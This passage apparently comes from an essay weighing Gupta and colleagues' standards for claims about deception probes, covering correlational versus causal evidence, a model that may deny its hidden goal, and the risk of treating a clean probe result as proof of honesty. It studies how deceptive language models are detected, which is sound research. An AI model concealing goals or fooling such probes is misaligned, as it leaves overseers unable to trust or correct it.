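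Gupta and colleagues warn against presenting a probe's correlation with its labels as evidence of internal goals. In the Bird Labs comparison, the researchers went beyond correlation by changing the customer's status, which changed the probe's scores. This is causal evidence about the scores, but it doesn't show that what the probe detects influences whether the model denies its goal.

One objection to these standards is that developers should act on weak evidence, rather than wait for strong evidence, when missing a deceptive model could be catastrophic and a false alarm would do little harm. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone-depleting chemicals, but reply that their standards apply to what researchers claim, not to when anyone may act. Weak evidence can already justify monitoring, outside evaluation and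 incident reports, but researchers should still describe it as weak, because exaggerated claims waste limited resources and damage the field's credibility.

The reply is persuasive, and it could go further for deception probes. When developers treat a probe finding no deception as proof that a model is honest, exaggerated claims about the probe lead to too little caution, rather than the excess caution the objection assumes.
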